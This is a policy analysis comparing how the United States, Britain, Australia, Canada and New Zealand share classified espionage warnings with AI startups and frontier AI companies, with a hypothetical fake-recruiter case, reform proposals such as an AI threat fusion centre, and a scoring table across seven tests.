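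If Anthropic's account is right, its engineers were in a similar position to the head of engineering in the invented startup, who had to cut access to the code and couldn't be told why. They might have fixed the problem faster if they had received the evidence along with the demand. They eventually fixed it with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

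The settlement did little to improve government warnings to Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the government, which can reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access to models, advance copies of its threat reports and joining the clearinghouse. Neither list includes a government promise to tell Anthropic when a foreign state is targeting its models.

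The order also made voluntary cooperation look less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't quite the process the company considered optimal. After this, companies will probably want a lawyer present when an official calls, even if the call is only to warn them about spying.

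The Commerce Department's order also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, Defense One reported, in the same month that Trump told the NSA to build partnerships with AI companies.

The damage does not seem to have lasted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described four months of bitter standoff before relations improved in late June, yet by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses in widely used encryption before publishing anything about them. Companies are evidently still willing to share very sensitive discoveries. It's harder to tell whether they would be as open about their own security failures, which an agency has to understand before it can give useful advice.

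### Britain: a tester outside the intelligence agencies

Britain's main contact with frontier companies is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, often before release. Anthropic says it worked with the institute, the American government and private testers in the weeks before Fable's launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. British ministers included the institute's findings about Mythos in their open letter to businesses in April.

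This is also capability information. The institute studies what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state, not which state is trying to steal the model. It doesn't intercept messages or run spies, so it has no secret warnings of its own to give.

Because the institute is outside the intelligence agencies, a company can show it an unreleased model without handing that model to an agency that also carries out hacking operations. The institute can also publish many of its results because they don't rely on human sources or intercepted communications. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the national security community and draw on the UK NCSC's expertise. The two bodies need each other because the institute knows how good the models are at hacking and the UK NCSC knows what real attackers are doing.

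The link could also carry warnings. If GCHQ learned that a foreign service was trying to copy a company's unreleased model, the institute's testers, who probably talk to that company's engineers every week, could at least tell the UK NCSC whom to call and which systems hold the model. The institute is itself a potential target whenever it has access to an unreleased model, because a foreign service that couldn't get the model from the developer might try to get it from the institute.

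Ministers have mostly asked AI companies for help, as security minister Dan Jarvis did in April when he proposed his bargain over intelligence and engineering talent. Cyber Shield, the UK NCSC's plan for AI agents that defend against attacks, has a similar purpose. If a frontier company's engineers help build those agents, they may need to see some of the intelligence the agents act on, and would then learn something about the attackers their own company also faces. But Cyber Shield is meant to protect Britain in general and gives AI developers no special place.

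British advice on securing AI is fairly good, but all of it is general. In November 2023 the UK NCSC and CISA published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies in the other three Five Eyes countries endorsed. In January 2025 the British government added a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security. Both cover protecting models and training data, and a frontier company's security team will already do most of what they recommend. Neither MI5 nor the UK NCSC has publicly announced a regular programme of briefings for AI developers on the states that target them. MI5 doesn't publish a list of the firms it talks to, so some companies may well be briefed privately.

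### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no publicly known warning channel dedicated to frontier AI companies. Their cyber agencies have co-signed guidance on AI security, including 2024 advice from the NSA's AI centre on deploying AI systems safely. Canada launched an AI safety institute in 2024, and Australia announced one in 2025. Like the British institute, both were set up to study the risks of AI and are not responsible for catching people who steal it.

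An AI company in Australia, Canada or New Zealand has to rely on the same channels as any other firm. The Australian Signals Directorate could notify it of suspicious activity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service could make a resiliency disclosure. These channels may be enough for now, because none of the three countries has a cluster of frontier developers. Canada has Cohere, which develops large language models in Toronto, but an agency can telephone one company without creating a programme for it.

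If a Canadian developer became a major target, the ban on CSIS naming other Canadian companies would matter more than the lack of a special channel. For example, CSIS would need the minister's approval to tell the developer that spies had recruited staff at its data-centre operator.

### When headquarters is in another country

Most frontier AI companies outside China are based in the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is in California. Anthropic and OpenAI have London offices, but the people who decide who may copy a model generally work in San Francisco. Allied agencies therefore often deal with a branch that can't make the most important changes.

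Suppose the fake recruiter gives up on the startup and befriends an engineer in the London office of a large American developer. MI5 learns of this, partly from an Australian tip, and can warn the head of the London office. She can talk to the engineer that afternoon, but she needs colleagues in California to restrict the engineer's access to the model. MI5 must therefore get permission for her to share the warning with them, and Australia must also agree if the warning includes its information.

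MI5 could instead ask the FBI to visit the company's headquarters. The agents would reach the people with the most authority, but they would be passing on another country's intelligence and could share only what MI5 and Australia had approved. If the company's security chief asked how far the recruitment had gone, the agents would have to send the question to London and wait for an answer.

It is probably best to brief the London and California offices at the same time, with the same approved wording. Otherwise staff will compare what they were told and find, for example, that only the London office knows which country the recruiter works for. They may then share the missing detail in an ordinary email, which MI5 would have wanted to prevent.

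The June order showed another weakness of depending on American companies. Its terms covered the British institute's testers and a British security engineer in Anthropic's London office, who would have lost the right to use the model she was helping to protect. Anthropic's programme for defenders had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but when the Commerce Department first allowed Mythos back, only American organisations got it. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of June.

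NSPM-11 makes one small provision for the allies. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies "as appropriate". The United States could then share a finding about a Chinese company's plans with British officials and permit them to use it. They would need further permission to repeat it to a developer in London, and it would be quicker if the Americans gave both permissions at the same time.

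## Comparing how the allies and the United States handle classification

A fair comparison needs several tests, because a country can be good at one part of warning firms and bad at another. New Zealand can protect thousands of customers through their internet providers without telling any of them which state is attacking. In the United States, an FBI agent can tell one founder a great deal while hundreds of other founders hear nothing.

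### Seven tests

- Reach: how many of the firms at risk hear anything?
- Detail: is the warning about this firm, or could it apply to any firm?
- Speed: how long after the agency finds out does the firm find out?
- Usefulness: can the person who hears the warning act on it, and tell the colleagues whose help they need?
- Source safety: could the attacker work out from the warning how the agency knew?
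- Reply: can the firm ask questions, correct mistakes and admit its own problems without suffering for it?
- Durability: would the channel still work after an election, a budget cut or the expiry of a law?

No system can do perfectly on all seven, because detail puts sources at risk and the checks that protect them take time.

Source safety is also nearly impossible to judge from outside. An agency won't announce that it lost a source through a careless warning, and if it has never lost one, that may be because it warns too few firms. Outsiders can only look at who handles the material and how many people see it.

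### One secret report, two companies

Suppose an agency's source inside a foreign intelligence service reports that the service has set up a recruitment firm as a front. The service is using the firm to befriend two engineers at a 40-person AI startup and one at the local office of a frontier AI company based in California. The service wants the startup's training code and the frontier company's newest model. Nobody at the startup has a security clearance, but a few of the frontier company's American staff do because the company works for the Pentagon.

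The same thing happens in four countries, each time with a locally registered company as the front. The firms would most like to know the front's name and which engineers it has approached, but the agency's priority is protecting its source.

In all four countries, officers first have to decide whether to warn anyone yet. If they watch the recruiter for another month, they may learn who runs him and whom else he is meeting. A warning would probably end that opportunity, so what is best for the firm can differ from what is best for the investigation, even when the law allows disclosure.

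**Britain.** MI5 could give the startup's founder the name of the front without asking a minister. Naming the engineers is harder, because there are limits on what MI5 may disclose for employment decisions, and a founder who hears that an engineer is taking a spy's money will be thinking about whether to keep employing them. MI5 might therefore speak to the two engineers first. The most likely obstacle is that nobody contacts the startup, since NPSA's advisers have bigger organisations to look after.

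MI5 should easily find the right person at the frontier company in London, if necessary through the AI Security Institute. It could tell that person as much as it could tell the startup's founder, but they would need permission to share the information with colleagues in California.

MI5 could also protect the engineers without telling either company anything. In November 2025 Britain's security minister said that NPSA would work more closely with professional networking sites to make them "a more hostile operating environment for foreign agents", according to Parallel Parliament's *China Espionage* (2025). If a site deleted the recruiter's profile for breaking its rules, he would have an ordinary explanation for losing it. Deleting the profile would do little to protect an engineer who had already moved the conversation to a private messaging app.

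**Canada.** CSIS could tell the founder that a foreign service wants her code and is using a recruitment firm as a front, but the 2024 law would stop it from naming the firm or the engineers. She and the engineers would have to share what each of them knew to understand everything that had happened.

The frontier company would face the same rule, which a foreign intelligence service could exploit by registering its front companies in Ontario. The Minister of Public Safety can approve a fuller disclosure. After a partial disclosure, the large company's government relations staff can press for the rest, while the startup's founder may not know that the minister has this power.

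**Australia.** ASIO has broad power to disclose information, so the founder could probably learn the front's name and which engineers it had approached. The bigger problem is that her company does no defence work, so ASIO is less likely to be in touch with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) mostly warns of malicious activity on computers, so it might get involved only if the recruiter sent an engineer an infected job description. The frontier company would hear much the same as the startup, and its local manager would have to refer the problem to California, as in Britain.

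**The United States.** The FBI would probably make the visit. If another agency owned the report, the FBI might have to request a tearline, which is the version that can be released. The writer could leave counterintelligence information out of it. If the tearline included the front's name, an agent could tell the founder the name.

In certain operational circumstances, the FBI can go further and give company staff short-term access to classified information after a shortened background check, according to the joint report that the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General compiled in December 2025. But the FBI authorised only 12 clearances for sharing cyber threats with company staff in 2023, and 19 in 2024. It may clear others for spy cases, which the report did not cover, but a startup founder cannot count on getting a clearance.

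The frontier company could learn the most. Cleared staff with a need to know could hear the secret version in a secure room, including how far the recruitment had gone and how reliable the source was. The company would also get help with vetting if the partnerships promised in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, start work. But the cleared staff could not pass the secret information to uncleared colleagues. If the engineer who manages access to the model were an Indian citizen, for example, they could not tell her why she should change that access that night.

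The countries differ mainly in whether officials contact the startup at all and whether they can name the front organisation. Officials can easily find the frontier company, so there the countries differ more in how much they tell it and whether the right people at the company can receive the information.

### What Parliament found in Britain

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2023), the MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, published a report on China that July that closely examined three areas, including industry and technology. The committee called the government's approach to Chinese espionage "completely inadequate" and poorly coordinated, according to Malay Mail (2023). It also thought the government had been slow to act and was still preoccupied with short-term or acute threats, according to Civil Service World's *China ‘targeting current and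 former civil servants’, ministers admit*. That focus would be bad for the startup in the example, because a recruiter may spend a year befriending an engineer before asking for anything.

The prime minister answered on the same day in *Intelligence and Security Committee Report* (Sunak, 2023), pointing to the new NPSA, whose work includes helping startups and countering deceptive approaches on networking sites. The UK government's full reply, *Government response to the ISC China report* (2023), followed on 14 September. In it, ministers acknowledged that Chinese recruitment schemes had tried to headhunt people with sensitive knowledge, including from industry, and that there was more work to do.

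The committee's verdict carries weight because its members can see secret evidence. But the committee was judging Britain's whole response to China, and NPSA was only four months old when the report came out, so the verdict is a poor guide to how well NPSA's advisers warn companies today.

In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee proposed an Office for Economic Security to coordinate policy and intelligence. The government rejected the proposal and fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). It considered the existing arrangements sufficient but promised to communicate more forthrightly through its Economic Security Advisory Service. The committee replied that companies find the state machinery "disjointed and confusing to navigate". The new office might have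 given a founder with doubts about a recruiter a more obvious place to call, but it would not have made classified information easier to release.

A joint committee of the UK Parliament made a related complaint about national security strategy, and the government had to respond in the 2026-27 session. The committee told ministers to avoid being "unduly opaque" about security challenges, to report progress every year and to review how they engage with industry. It thought a lack of engagement made it harder to win support for the government's plans. This criticism concerns what ministers say in public, which is often limited more by habit than by classification.

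### What auditors found in the United States

American inspectors general must report every two years on how agencies carry out the 2015 information-sharing law, and they have raised similar problems each time. In the report for 2017 and 2018, they found progress but listed classification levels among the barriers, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019). In the report for 2021 and 2022, they judged agencies' policies sufficient but found that long-standing policy and technical problems hindered rapid sharing, according to CyberScoop.

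Few company employees get clearances for this purpose, according to the December 2025 report, which covers 2023 and 2024. The Department of Homeland Security authorised 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI's 31 bring the total to fewer than 700 people in two years, in a country with millions of companies. The departments of Defense, Commerce and the Treasury authorised none specifically for sharing cyber threats with companies. ASD sent more than 1,100 notifications based on secret material in a single year, and nobody needed a clearance to read them. The comparison is rough, since one cleared person can attend many briefings and a notification is a single message.

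The Department of Homeland Security gave more people security clearances in 2024, even though its cyber agency, CISA, had just closed its classified service for companies after judging it poor value. The clearances were still useful, because CISA holds monthly classified briefings for operators of critical infrastructure. But CISA's decision to close the service is some of the best evidence against classified channels, because CISA had run one for years.

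The inspectors generally rated the agencies' sharing with one another as timely and made no recommendations. But they counted information as timely if an agency shared it "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that spent weeks with lawyers could still qualify.

The Justice Department reported that some companies hold back because they expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring business or regulatory trouble, or because they still worry about antitrust law, although the 2015 Act was supposed to settle that. The Energy Department reported that companies are also tired of receiving so many indicators of such uneven quality.

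*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), by Congress's auditor, GAO, also looked at the same problem from the recipients' side. It reviewed 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations, and found 11 methods of sharing information about cyber threats. One outside organisation said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. That is a single case, but a recruiter could get everything he wanted in that time. Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information was a problem for 13 of the 21 bodies, according to MSSP Alert's *GAO warns information sharing needed to defend critical infrastructure from cyber attackers*. All 14 agencies admitted that they had not fully solved the problems in their sectors, and GAO had been reporting on barriers to sharing since 2004.

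GAO wanted CISA to decide whether these methods were the right mix and whether to drop any. By September 2025, CISA had described new briefings but had not shown that it had compared them with the old methods. When an agency keeps adding methods without dropping any, it is harder for a startup to know where to go.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credits the 2015 Act with helping agencies and companies share more information, but notes that several long-standing barriers remain.

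All this work concerns cyber threats, and GAO's 2023 review concerns critical infrastructure, so neither covers a fake recruiter approaching staff at an AI startup. The United States also looks worse partly because its auditors publish so much. The FBI was five months late at least once. MI5 may have been later, but no public auditor records its delays.

### What nobody has measured

None of the five countries publishes figures on how often a warning stopped a theft. GAO criticised the White House in 2023 for planning eight information-sharing initiatives without measures of their results. The Office of the National Cyber Director agreed that the measures were missing but rejected the recommendation to add them. In December 2024 its officials said they planned to include such measures in the strategy's plan for fiscal 2026, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

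The allies publish even less about results, although the Australian Signals Directorate reports how many incidents its tip-offs helped victims find. No independent review of Australian, Canadian or New Zealand warnings to technology companies appears to be public.

The Business Council of Canada's *Economic security legislation will protect Canadians* contrasts the detailed intelligence that MI5 and the FBI could share with the generalities CSIS was then allowed to offer. But the council was lobbying for a change in the law, and it was comparing legal powers. MI5's broad power to share intelligence does not show how often it does so.

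Agencies could publish better figures without exposing anybody. For each specific warning, an agency could record when it learned of the threat, when it told the firm and what the firm did next. Once a year, it could publish the median delay in warning firms and the share of firms that acted. A foreign service would learn nothing about any particular source from a median of, say, 19 days, but Parliament or Congress could ask why the delay wasn't shorter.

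### The case for writing warnings for release from the start

In most cases an analyst writes a classified report, and someone later works out what companies can be told. The analyst could instead write the classified report and a version for companies on the same day. The person who knows the source best would then decide what is safe to share while the details were fresh, and the company version would be ready before anyone asked for it.

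The Treasury's complaint about declassified indicators that arrive without context supports this, because a later editor who isn't sure why a detail matters will tend to cut it. One Treasury office now rewrites intelligence about threats to banks at an unclassified level, and the department's intelligence office verifies the facts before the warning goes out.

An unclassified warning also solves several problems for the companies in the example. The startup's founder can read it in her own office. At the frontier company, the Indian engineer who manages access can read it and discuss it with her manager in California without a secure room.

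Agencies could require a release version only when a secret report identifies a company or an industry as a target. Most secret reports never concern a company, so this would avoid most of the thousands of unneeded paragraphs that a rule covering every report would produce. The American tearline rules already come close to requiring this, and narrowing their exception for counterintelligence would help more than creating another programme.

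A writer can also satisfy the rule with a warning that is easy to clear but too vague to be useful, such as "Foreign states are interested in AI companies." To catch this, a second officer who has not seen the secret version could read each draft and try to name one thing the company should do differently. If the officer cannot, the draft would go back to the writer.

Some facts will still be unsafe to release, however carefully an analyst words them. An agency could then wait, or tell someone it trusts to keep the secret.

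### The case for a standing classified channel

Governments can share secrets with companies much more easily when arrangements for doing so already exist. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that the US government collects intelligence it "cannot reasonably share" with the companies that need it most. Officials have sometimes found a way, as when the Senate Intelligence Committee arranged a series of classified sessions at which intelligence officials briefed business and academic leaders on China (The Washington Times, 2022). But these sessions depended on senators taking an interest, and a company that noticed a warning sign a month later had no session to attend.

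In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center. Hersman works at GovAI, a research organisation, and used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Staff with security clearances, from government and the frontier AI companies, would work at the centre in secure rooms with classified computers. The companies would receive intelligence and report suspicious users, dangerous answers from their models and signs that a foreign state was targeting them.

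Her best argument concerns threats that an unclassified warning cannot describe usefully. Suppose an agency knows which questions a foreign weapons laboratory is asking AI models as it tries to make a pathogen more dangerous. A frontier company could use those questions to train a filter that blocks similar ones. But publishing them in an advisory would teach other laboratories what to ask, and without them the company could not use the advisory to train its filter.

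Hersman also proposes safeguards for companies that might otherwise refuse to take part. The centre could not pass their reports to regulators or the police for punishment, and it would stay separate from the agencies' own spying. Companies would help run it and would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. She wants legal protection as well, because a company that sends the government a finding about weapons can break export control law, so staying silent is safer. After the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, companies would need protections like these before they reported anything embarrassing.

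In *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino propose giving the job to an existing office, ODNI, which would become the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. ODNI would work with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which knows more about what companies are reporting, and would send industry each warning at whatever classification level suited it. They also suggest that the NSA extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and data centres, which is close to what NSPM-11 ordered.

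The playbook's most practical idea is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts whom the government would clear in advance and call on when needed. Vetting requires a confirmed need for clearance, and membership of the corps could provide one before a crisis began. A frontier company with two reservists on its security team would then have cleared staff to send when an agency called.

ODNI may be a less natural choice for the new channels than the playbook suggests. It told the inspectors general that it shared no classified indicators with companies in 2023 or 2024. It does have outreach experience, because the playbook models the channels on ODNI's Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, which works with local governments and infrastructure companies. But it would still have to learn how to share classified information with companies, or leave that to the FBI and the NSA.

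Hersman, the leading advocate of a classified channel, expects the clearing of company staff to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. She thinks it is neither realistic nor appropriate to spread the most sensitive information widely through frontier companies, especially those with foreign staff. She would rely on a core of cleared experts and give others access to one secret at a time when necessary. She also calls tearlines and the automatic lowering of classification over time "essential", so analysts would still need to write for release under her approach.

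Her centre would not help much with the fake recruiter at first, because she would begin with biological threats, where she sees the widest agreement and the largest gap. It could add other subjects later. The centre is also meant for frontier companies, so the 40-person startup would hear from it only if someone wrote a tearline and someone else thought to send it.

Hersman thinks a fully joint centre with the allies would be too complicated and slow to negotiate. She prefers a network that could start with the existing link between American and British model testers and later include all of the Five Eyes, if they can deal with export controls. Until then, a secret warning that reached the cleared staff in California might not reach the engineer's manager in London.

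### Scoring each system

The scores below are judgements based on the rules, the published figures and the two-company case. "Unknown" means no public information supports a score. The two kinds of firm share a row where their situations hardly differ. New Zealand has published too little about its warnings to technology companies for a fair score.

Durability is easier to judge than most of the other tests because Britain and the United States have both changed governments recently. NPSA and Secure Innovation began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept both and began paying for security reviews. In the United States, the administration that took office in January 2025 soon closed the main forum for officials and companies, and CISA lost staff.

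| Test | Firm | Britain | Australia | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Startup | Fair: free alerts and subsidised reviews, but few firms use them | Fair: thousands of notifications a year, mostly about hacking | Poor: 28 disclosures in 2024, to recipients of every kind | Fair: any firm can call the FBI, but most partnerships exclude startups |
| Reach | Frontier company | Fair: regular contact with model testers, no announced briefings on spies | Fair: few developers, so a phone call may be enough | Fair: same as Australia | Good: several agencies are already in regular contact |
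| Detail | Startup | Good: MI5 can name the front, though staff names are harder | Good: the law lets ASIO name the front | Poor: CSIS needs the minister's approval to name a Canadian front | Fair: a tearline may leave out counterintelligence |
| Detail | Frontier company | Good: same as for a startup | Good: same as for a startup | Poor: same rule, though a large firm can press the minister | Good: cleared staff can hear the secret version |
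| Speed | Startup | Unknown: MI5 publishes no timings | Fair: clearing cyber warnings is routine; no timings for spy cases | Unknown: CSIS must first inform a federal department | Poor: seven days for a normal tearline request, and one known delay of five months |
| Speed | Frontier company | Unknown: telling California needs further permission | Unknown: same problem as Britain | Unknown: same as for a startup | Fair: officials can brief cleared staff before a tearline is ready |
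| Usefulness | Startup | Good: the founder can act the same day and share approved wording | Good: same as Britain | Fair: the founder can restrict access but cannot search for the front | Fair: she can act, but may want a lawyer first |
| Usefulness | Frontier company | Fair: the people who control the model are abroad | Fair: same as Britain | Poor: same problem, and no name to pass on | Fair: foreign engineers cannot hear the secret version |
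| Source safety | Both | Probably good: advisers work inside MI5 and GCHQ | Probably good: advisers work inside ASIO and ASD | Probably good: advisers work inside CSIS and the signals agency | Fair: more agencies may handle each report |
| Reply | Startup | Fair: it can report to MI5 but has no right to an answer | Good: ASD is not a regulator, and the law limits how regulators use reports | Fair: CSIS answers its phone at any hour but may say little | Fair: the FBI will listen, but legal protection for sharing may lapse on 11 December |
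| Reply | Frontier company | Good: it can talk to testers outside the intelligence agencies | Good: same as for a startup | Fair: same as for a startup | Poor: the government is also its customer and can restrict its models |
| Durability | Both | Good: the main bodies survived a change of government | Good: permanent agencies and laws | Fair: a permanent law, but a new practice | Poor: an expiring law, cuts at CISA and partnerships based on a memo; FBI offices are safer |
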